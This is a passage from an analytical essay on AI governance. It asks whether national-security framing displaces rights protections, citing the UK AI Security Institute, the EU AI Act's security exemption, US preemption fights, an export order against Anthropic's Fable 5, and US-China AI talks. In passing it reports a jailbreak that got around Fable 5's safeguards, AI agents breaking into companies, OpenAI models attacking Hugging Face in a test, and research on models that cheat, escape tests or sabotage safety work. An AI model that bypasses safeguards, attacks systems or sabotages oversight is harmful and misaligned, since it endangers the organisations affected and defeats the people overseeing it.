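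Other American decisions support Carvao. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties on AI developers and had sections on civil rights, privacy and workers. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan then recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guidance on AI risk, on free speech grounds. American policy therefore gave more weight to both survival and rights in 2023 and less to both in 2025. If the two had been competing, one should have gained when the other lost. The race with China may still have contributed to the decline, since Trump's officials used it to argue against regulation of every kind.

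### What the British institute studies now

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, first published in May 2025, shows which subjects remained after the institute changed its name. It lists six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Human influence covers manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. Societal resilience covers changes in the labour market, overreliance on AI and unreliable AI in essential services. The institute added societal resilience in 2025, after it had dropped bias.

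Between January and late October 2026, the AI Security Institute published about 40 posts on its blog. No title or summary mentions bias, discrimination or rights. More than a quarter of the posts are about cyberattacks or cyber defence, and many others deal with models that cheat, escape from tests or sabotage safety research. But some cover present harms to ordinary people. The institute's researchers studied whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, why chatbots flatter their users, and how much AI raises productivity at work. In 2025 they also studied whether chatbots misinform voters.

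The institute still works on ethics in a broad sense, so critics who say it studies only catastrophes are wrong. But it no longer asks whether AI treats one person worse than another. Its current questions are mostly about harm to the population or to everybody who uses a chatbot. A study of overreliance, for example, is about the public as a whole. In the earlier experiment, the researchers could point to a particular teenager who got worse advice because her parents were poorer, and she could in principle have complained. In securitisation theory's terms, the referent object has moved from the individual towards society.

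Oldenburg and Papyshev are more favourable. They describe the institute as balancing long-term dangers with current harms, and include bias among the subjects it covers. The description of balance is fair, but the inclusion of bias is hard to reconcile with the government's own announcement.

Kyle's defence is also weaker now than when he made it. He said in 2025 that his department would look after both security and bias, but the AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. In October 2026 the institute was listed with the National Cyber Security Centre as a joint issuer of the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). By then AI agents had broken into real companies, including during one of the institute's own tests, and ignoring this would have been negligent. Some of the institute's focus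 on hacking is therefore a response to events that it would have needed to address whatever it was called.

### Rights in the wording of official texts

If security talk were driving out rights, official documents should show it. In their comparison of official texts from 2023 to 2025, Guo and Zhang built a network of about 50 terms for each of China, the United States and the EU. A term has many links if the writers of those texts connect it with many other subjects.

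| Term | US: links to the 49 other terms | US: times used | EU: links to the 49 other terms | EU: times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 19 | 152 | 13 | 320 |
| Right | 18 | 105 | 15 | 195 |
| Safety | 14 | 26 | 14 | 154 |
| Security | 12 | 25 | 12 | 93 |

The table converts the published scores into numbers of links. In the American network, "risk" had the most links, "right" and "AI" tied for second, and "privacy" followed with 17. "Discrimination" had as many links as "security" and appeared almost twice as often. The European network centred on "high risk", the legal category that triggers most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, and "fundamental rights" had as many links as "right". On this evidence, security had not pushed rights out of the official vocabulary in either the US or Europe.

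The American result is weaker than it looks. The texts include Biden's 2023 order, which has been rescinded, and the most common American term, "automated system", is also the central term of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published by Biden's White House in 2022. Guo and Zhang give only examples of their documents, so a reader can't tell how much of the American network comes from a government that has left office. The network also can't show displacement, which is a change over time, because it mixes 2023 with 2025. It would look the same whether rights language had held steady or collapsed in the last year.

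In the American texts, "right" was not among the 20 words most closely tied to "safety", so an American official told to concentrate on safety could do so without considering rights at all. In the European texts, "fundamental rights" was among the 20. But when Guo and Zhang looked for terms with links to other influential terms, the top European ones were "conformity assessment", "notified body" and "quality management", which all belong to the procedure for certifying a product. "Right" scored close to zero. European officials write about AI as a threat to rights but deal with it largely through paperwork that manufacturers complete, as they would for a lift or a pacemaker.

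In March 2024 Biden's budget office required federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to AI that it called "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". Under Trump, the office replaced those instructions in April 2025 and put both categories under the heading "high-impact". Agencies must still assess the effects of such systems, keep a person in charge and let people appeal against decisions. Much of the protection stayed even though the label no longer mentions rights, so a policy's vocabulary can be a misleading guide to its content. Both versions excluded national security systems.

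*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) offers a reason why one framing might crowd out another. It compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the danger of extinction, wants a global "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that technology and free markets can solve every material problem, and that regulation stands in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each manifesto treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. A reader who accepts one manifesto will therefore find the other remedies irrelevant.

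This makes displacement plausible, but it applies equally to rights advocates. If oppressive institutions are bound to make AI oppressive, as the third manifesto suggests, testing models for the ability to make weapons can look like a diversion. Oldenburg and Papyshev also studied only one text from each camp. They argue that such visions are entering policy, but acknowledge that they do not know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. They suggest interviewing the people involved.

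### The security exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The clearest case of a security label reducing legal protection is the EU's AI Act of 2024, the AI law that deals most extensively with rights. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes duties on people who build or use high-risk systems, including systems that help decide who gets welfare benefits. It doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

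Suppose a city expects a large demonstration. The Act lets the police scan the crowd with live facial recognition only for a short list of reasons, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally only after a judge or an independent authority has approved it. If an intelligence service scans the same crowd for national security purposes, none of these conditions applies. If the service later passes its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies again.

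The exclusion widened during the negotiations. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to leave out only systems with an exclusively military purpose. The Council, which represents the member governments, added defence and national security in December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament kept the narrower wording, but the final text largely follows the Council's version. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists who obtained records of the Council's meetings, reported in 2025 that France had pushed especially hard for the wider exclusion.

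Governments had a respectable legal argument that the EU's power to regulate intelligence agencies was doubtful, because its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. They also argued that intelligence work has its own operational needs and national rules, and that international law is a better guide to the use of weapons than a product safety law. If an agency had to register its surveillance tools in a public database, its targets would learn what to avoid.

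Civil liberties groups, including European Digital Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, opposed a blanket exclusion. They pointed out that governments decide for themselves what counts as national security, and that some had recently used spyware against journalists and opposition politicians. They also cited an October 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The ruling only partly supports their position. It concerned governments that had ordered telephone and internet companies to keep or hand over data, and the judges said that national law governs what agencies do themselves, without imposing duties on companies.

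People under surveillance by an intelligence agency still have some protection. The European Convention on Human Rights covers national security, and in 2021 the court that enforces it ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy. But that judgment came eight years after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme. The AI Act, if it covered national security, would set conditions before anyone used an AI system. Those conditions would protect a person who never learns that a secret system has misjudged them much better than a later court ruling could.

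The timing of the exclusion weakens it as evidence for the displacement claim. The Council settled its position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost six months before the statement on extinction, so neither the alarm about human survival nor the recent race for the most advanced models can have produced the exclusion. The EU's 2016 data protection law leaves out national security in much the same way. European governments extended an old practice to a new technology, which is what one would expect from Didier Bigo's work on the routines of security officials.

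The later negotiations also count against a simple trade-off between security and rights. In 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, legislators added rules for general-purpose models that might pose a "systemic risk". That year the Parliament also won a requirement that public bodies and some companies assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The two additions came from largely different campaigns, and neither prevented the other. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, it justified the delay by late technical standards and the burden on business rather than security.

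There is therefore good evidence for a narrow version of the legal claim, that people lose specific protections when a government treats a use of AI that affects them as a national security matter. There is little sign so far that alarm about advanced AI has weakened the law for everyone else.

### Following priorities over time

Most of the remaining disagreement is about cause, which a single survey or a pooled set of documents can't settle. Researchers would have to follow the same institutions from before 2022, when few officials treated general-purpose AI as a danger, until after the break-ins of 2026. They would have to measure how those institutions use scarce resources: committee hearing time, research budgets, staff posts and enforcement cases.

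A study of whether security framing displaces rights and ethics would have to separate amounts from shares. A legislature might spend 20 hours on AI one year, 10 of them on discrimination, and 60 hours three years later, 12 of them on discrimination. Time spent on discrimination would have risen, perhaps because alarm about AI made the whole subject respectable. Its share would have fallen from 50% to 20%, which a critic could call displacement. But the extra hours on AI may have come from housing or farming, in which case rights advocates would have no grounds for complaint about AI policy.

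Researchers could test whether security work displaces rights work by comparing the months before and after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. The test would be fairly clean because no rights regulator or legislature had planned for the disclosure. If work on discrimination fell quickly in the bodies that took up the incident and held steady in those that did not, displacement would be the most likely explanation. If that work had been falling since early 2025, growth policy or American pressure would be a better explanation. Researchers could also compare Britain's institute with similar ones in other countries that kept "safety" in their names, provided they look at what each institute tests as well as its name.

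Researchers would still need to interview officials, because budgets don't show why decisions were made. The officials who removed bias from the British institute's remit know whether they acted out of concern about terrorists, investors or the White House, but no researcher has published their answer.

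## Does security framing loosen or tighten control of AI at home?

Within two weeks in 2026, national security was a reason first for delaying and then for adopting a US executive order on vetting the most advanced AI models. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," President Trump told reporters when he put off signing the order on 21 May, adding that he did not want anything to get in the way of that lead. The version he signed on 2 June cited the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI raises. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reported for the Associated Press that it was not immediately clear how far the two versions differed.

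The order he signed was mild. Developers may let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before release, but they don't have to. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the text expressly disclaims any licensing system. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to rebuild something it had dismantled in its first year.

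### The argument for removing rules

Abiri, a law professor, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". Under it, a government gives up safety oversight now in exchange for a lead over its rival, and plans to write the rules later, once it is ahead. He argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions are true: that a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more to a country's security than lightly governed AI takes away.

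AI companies made much the same case when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic used the race to argue both for removing barriers to rapid deployment and for giving federal agencies the ability to test any powerful model quickly.

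Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models reported in Stanford University's AI Index. The fall from nine to two per cent comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which wrote which. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

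Those figures are nearly two years old, and later estimates, including Justin Lin's, suggest that the gap persists. Abiri shows convincingly that no single advance stays exclusive for long, but the overall American lead can still last. If Chinese companies take eight months to match each American model, and the Americans have a better one by then, the Americans are still ahead.

Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in recent years.

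These examples show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but they don't show that regulation costs nothing. Companies that complete a sandbox were probably better than average before they entered it. Drug reviews sped up largely because the 1992 law made companies pay fees, which let the regulator hire more reviewers. Abiri grants that badly designed rules can be expensive. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

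His evidence from China is more useful, because American opponents of regulation often assume that Chinese developers face no such obstacles. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and Baidu waited about six months for approval of its ERNIE Bot. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the authorities had standardised the paperwork. Beijing has made a small regulation sacrifice of its own. The final version of its 2023 rules dropped two parts of the draft that would have slowed Chinese companies, blanket licensing and a demand for accuracy that developers could not have met, but it kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values", which protects the Party.

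A country can also compete and regulate at the same time. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that American engineers developed the first formal methods of risk analysis during the nuclear arms race, when the rivalry with the Soviet Union was at least as serious as the one with China is now.

The hardest assumption to test is that getting ahead makes a country safer on balance. Abiri expects deregulation to make it less safe at every stage. In the near term, deregulation removes labels that record where a picture or video came from, and the liability that would make platforms act on fakes. In the next few years, it weakens the checks that keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. Later, it encourages developers to cut corners on systems they may not be able to control. The argument about biology seems stronger than the one about fakes, because a Russian intelligence unit with its own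 model can ignore American labelling rules, while an amateur who wants help with a pathogen is more likely to use a product an American company sells to the public.

### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. As Abiri recounts, the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Many Republicans did not want to cancel state laws that protected children and artists when Congress had offered nothing in their place. In securitisation theory's terms, the ban's supporters made a securitising move, and the enabling audience, the Senate, rejected it.

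Republican leaders then tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December 2025. Trump acted without Congress that month, issuing an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every such federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's legal argument is broadly right, because federal law overrides state law, but Congress has to pass that law or give an agency the power to make it.

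By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted a bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. In return, the bill would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, keeps the three-year freeze and has not passed either. Supporters of the race argument have therefore gone a year and a half without winning a federal ban on state AI laws, and they have had to cut the proposed term from ten years to three and add federal rules.

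### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A supporter of deregulation can reply to Abiri that a government doesn't need standing rules if it can act quickly when a particular model proves dangerous. The Trump administration tried this ten days after the June executive order.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

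Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives conflicting accounts from the two sides. A source familiar with the calls said that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to the company said that officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

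At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order cited national security without giving details. The company said it had seen the jailbreak expose only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model, but it wanted a statutory process that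 was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Officials saw it differently. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business reported that the workaround had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, the government had good reason to hurry, because Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people.

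The published evidence favours Anthropic, but the company supplied most of it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got the model to write code exploiting one flaw, and that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, the order did not keep this capability from foreign hackers, who could have got it from a company in Beijing. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the administration also thought the controls were unjustified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable", according to the law firm Steptoe.

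On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says that testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see what danger the order removed.

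The government also got promises in return, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed in a letter, according to the German broadcaster DW. The first was a commitment to detect and address security risks proactively. In a post on X reported by Fortune (Bove, 2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, using the researchers' term to mean something closer to loyalty.

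### Was it an extraordinary measure?

The order looks like something normal rules would not allow, since officials acted within hours, kept their reasons secret and shut people out by nationality. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls were the wrong tool. These controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but the Commerce Department named no such use when it cut a whole class of people off from a service already on the market.

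But the legal basis was fairly ordinary. American export law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In 2018 Congress also exempted export control decisions from most of the usual requirements for public consultation and judicial review. The Commerce Department therefore didn't have to argue that the danger justified breaking the rules, because Congress had written the exception into them years earlier. This is what the Paris School would expect, and it resembles Basaran's finding about airport waiting zones.

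The order is probably best described as an extraordinary use of an ordinary power. It was one of the most forceful things an American government has done to an AI company. A strict reader of the 1998 theory could defensibly say that no securitisation took place in June, since no audience had to accept anything, but that reading would miss the order's force.

Speed alone doesn't make an order improper. The American aviation regulator also acted within days when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but its published order cited new evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking. The Atlantic Council's proposals would bring AI closer to that practice. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.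 The controls on Fable 5 might have met these requirements, but Anthropic could have contested the finding and Congress would have seen it.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" means in the June executive order. Fox Business's sources said officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new policy. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government before release. Other developers will have noticed that cooperating did not protect Anthropic, and that refusing would probably have been worse. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expects that taking part may become an industry norm.

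### Chips and military contracts

Governments have also used security arguments both for and against selling chips to China. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to slow China's military use of AI. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the controls to a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in a quarter. The administration reversed this a few months later. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200, if the government received 25% of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, while opponents argued that they would strengthen its army. Governments don't usually take a share of the revenue from sales that threaten national security, so the 25% charge suggests that commercial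 motives had some weight.

Abiri thinks the controls have failed to preserve a lead, and his main example is DeepSeek, which trained a model comparable to OpenAI's for about $6 million. The example is weaker than it looks, because Abiri says the total cost of development was probably much higher, and DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

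In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, security arguments loosened limits on the government and increased its control over a company. Anthropic's terms did not allow the armed forces to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Defence Department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, the law President Biden had used to impose reporting duties on AI developers. In March the Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to the Atlantic Council.

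The threat is hard to reconcile with the designation, because the threat implies that the government can't do without Anthropic's models, while the designation implies that they are too risky to use. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight wars. That justifies buying from someone else, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic is a danger to the country. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked some of the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The litigation was still under way in July.

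### What the public wants

Two large surveys suggest that politicians who cite the AI race to justify removing rules are not following public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. To estimate how much each feature mattered, they randomly varied whether the proposals put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

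People chose a proposal that put safety first about 56% of the time and one that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap roughly four times as large as for either of the proposals' other features. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while China had the weakest, which fell just short of statistical significance. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. Those with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred it less strongly than everyone else, which may matter because most people who make AI policy belong to that group.

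Fear of AI can also lead people to support its military use. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, from systems that advise a commander to weapons that kill without human approval. They had predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would support these uses less, but those people supported them more, either slightly or considerably depending on how one reads the positive association.

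Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people think their own country must have a technology if it is dangerous. Fully autonomous killing was still the least popular use in all nine countries.

The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous can want both strict rules for companies and a well-armed military. But both surveys measured how risky people already thought AI was and did not change it, so neither shows that making people more afraid would change their views on policy. For example, someone who follows the news closely might see AI as more powerful, and therefore as both riskier and more useful in war.

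The two surveys also did not test the race framing. To test it, researchers would have some people read that China is catching up and others read nothing about China, then ask both groups how strictly they would regulate AI companies. The best-known similar experiment, a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, varied what people read about an AI arms race with China, but asked them about military investment and cooperation with China, not about rules at home. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence whether talk of a race makes voters more willing to give up regulation.

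### Cause or justification?

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before the current AI race. The notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a 2018 Senate hearing on privacy included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri cites these notes along with the 2025 submissions. Because the industry has drawn the same conclusion from rivalry over social media and over AI, it probably opposed regulation before it began citing China.

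It is harder to tell whether the framing affects politicians' decisions. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump refused to sign the order in May after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. His public remarks fit two explanations. He may have wanted to please the callers and mentioned China because it sounded better, or they may have persuaded him by talking about China, in which case the framing did affect the decision.

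The industry had not asked for the June order against Anthropic, so the government was not simply giving companies what they wanted. The earlier quarrel may have contributed to the order. Ten days before it, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned O'Brien that the new vetting policy was vague enough that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with, and named Anthropic. OpenAI faced several inquiries after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, but apparently no comparable order. This difference in treatment is only weak evidence of a grudge, because OpenAI's models were in a test and Anthropic's were on sale.

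The security framing more clearly affected which tool the government chose. The Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, whereas a regulator who saw the model as a faulty product would have asked who might misuse it. The order's terms barred a Canadian engineer who worked on the model's safeguards but allowed an American criminal to use it. The criminal was kept out only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

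The race framing has also worked much better for presidents than for legislators. Trump could cite security to rescind Biden's order, set up a task force against state laws and restrict a model without a vote. In Congress, the same kind of argument has so far produced neither a ban on state laws nor a federal law on frontier models. This helps to explain how the framing can loosen and tighten control at once, since it has weakened support for published general rules and left officials with broad powers to deal with companies one at a time. Security powers can also be used to make general rules, as when Biden used a security law to impose the same reporting duties on every large developer. But those duties also rested on an executive order, so Trump was able to revoke them in a day.

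## Does security framing help the United States and China reach agreement?

An American president can restrict an American AI model within hours by citing national security, but he needs Xi Jinping's consent to restrict one in China. There are two opposing theories about whether security framing makes that consent more likely. One is that great powers fail to protect humanity because each puts its own security first. The other is that a state guarding itself against a shared danger often protects its rivals too.

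### The Baruch Plan

The political scientist Nathan Sears developed the pessimistic theory in a 2023 doctoral dissertation on why states fail to securitise threats to all humanity. He argued that securitisation succeeds only if the great powers agree to put the common danger first. They usually don't, because each sees its rival as the more urgent threat and judges every proposal by how it would change the balance of power.

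Sears's central case is the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. That March, a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal designed a system of control. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from diverting uranium from power stations to bombs, so they wanted an international body to own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with the uranium mines. Any government caught running such an activity itself would then clearly be cheating.

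President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added penalties. On 14 June he told the commission that it faced a choice between "the quick and the dead". He proposed that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the treaty. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

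Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. This would have disarmed the only country with bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them. But the Soviets also had understandable objections to Baruch's plan. Under it, the Americans would keep their bombs during the transition while everyone else gave up the chance to build one. Foreigners would manage mines and factories on Soviet soil, under a body in which the United States and its friends had a majority and the Soviet Union had no veto.

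Neither government acted as though it expected an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and in July 1946, during the talks, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 31 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

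The case fits Sears's theory well, since both governments talked about saving humanity while each made proposals that would have left the other exposed. It doesn't prove that thinking in terms of national security caused the failure, because Stalin might have built the bomb whatever the Americans offered. The theory can also become circular, because an analyst who takes a failed agreement as proof that the great powers put themselves first will never find a case that contradicts it. A fair test has to judge governments' priorities by what they did before the outcome was known.

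### Nixon and biological weapons

National and global securitisation can also work together, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept. The end of the American biological weapons programme is a good example.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the disposal of the American stockpile. He warned publicly of their "potentially uncontrollable consequences", but much of the case for giving them up rested on the national interest. The weapons were unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said in private, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Biological weapons were also cheap, so American research might show poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

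Nixon asked for nothing in return. He made Americans and everyone else safer by making the weapons less attractive to copy. His decision also helped diplomats negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. The American decision still made sense, because its benefits to the United States did not depend on Soviet honesty.

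The optimistic theory works for measures of this kind, which benefit a state whatever its rival does. Protecting AI models from theft is one example, and keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons is probably another. Slowing down the most capable AI would require the kind of trust needed in the two-state game if a government thinks its rival would use the time to take the lead. The weapon Nixon gave up also had little military value to him, and neither Washington nor Beijing sees advanced AI that way. If both theories are partly right, the two governments should agree on precautions that each wants anyway and fail to agree on limits that would take away an advantage from either of them.

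### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The two leaders did better on a narrower subject. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in nearly the same words. Three years earlier, Schmidt's commission had recommended seeking such a commitment from China. Neither side gave up much, since the United States had already adopted this policy in 2022 and few leaders would want to let a computer start a nuclear war. The statement still has some value,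 because a government has more reason to fear a sudden attack if it doubts that humans control its rival's weapons. But it is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

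Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September during trade consultations in the United States. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

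The two governments describe the agreement slightly differently. The table compares the White House's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
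| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Rights, in the passage on AI | No mention | No mention |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the Chinese ministry used "AI" throughout. Unlike researchers, Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, because he dislikes the older term. So the dialogue's title doesn't show that the American government has accepted the fear of human extinction. Trump has repeatedly dismissed that fear, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control.

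The lack of a definition matters more than the difference in names. As Berkowitz points out, it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

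The omission of rights is unsurprising because the two governments were discussing dangers that one country's AI might pose to the other. That subject excludes people whose own government uses AI to watch them, such as dissidents in China or immigrants in the United States.

Trump has also said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The remark fits the first version of the two-state game, in which each side does best by racing, whereas an incident channel makes sense only if both sides can be hurt. A government can believe both things, so it can agree to share warnings of accidents while it continues to race. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that during Xi's visit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The channel would warn of accidents without requiring either side to do anything to prevent them.

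### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

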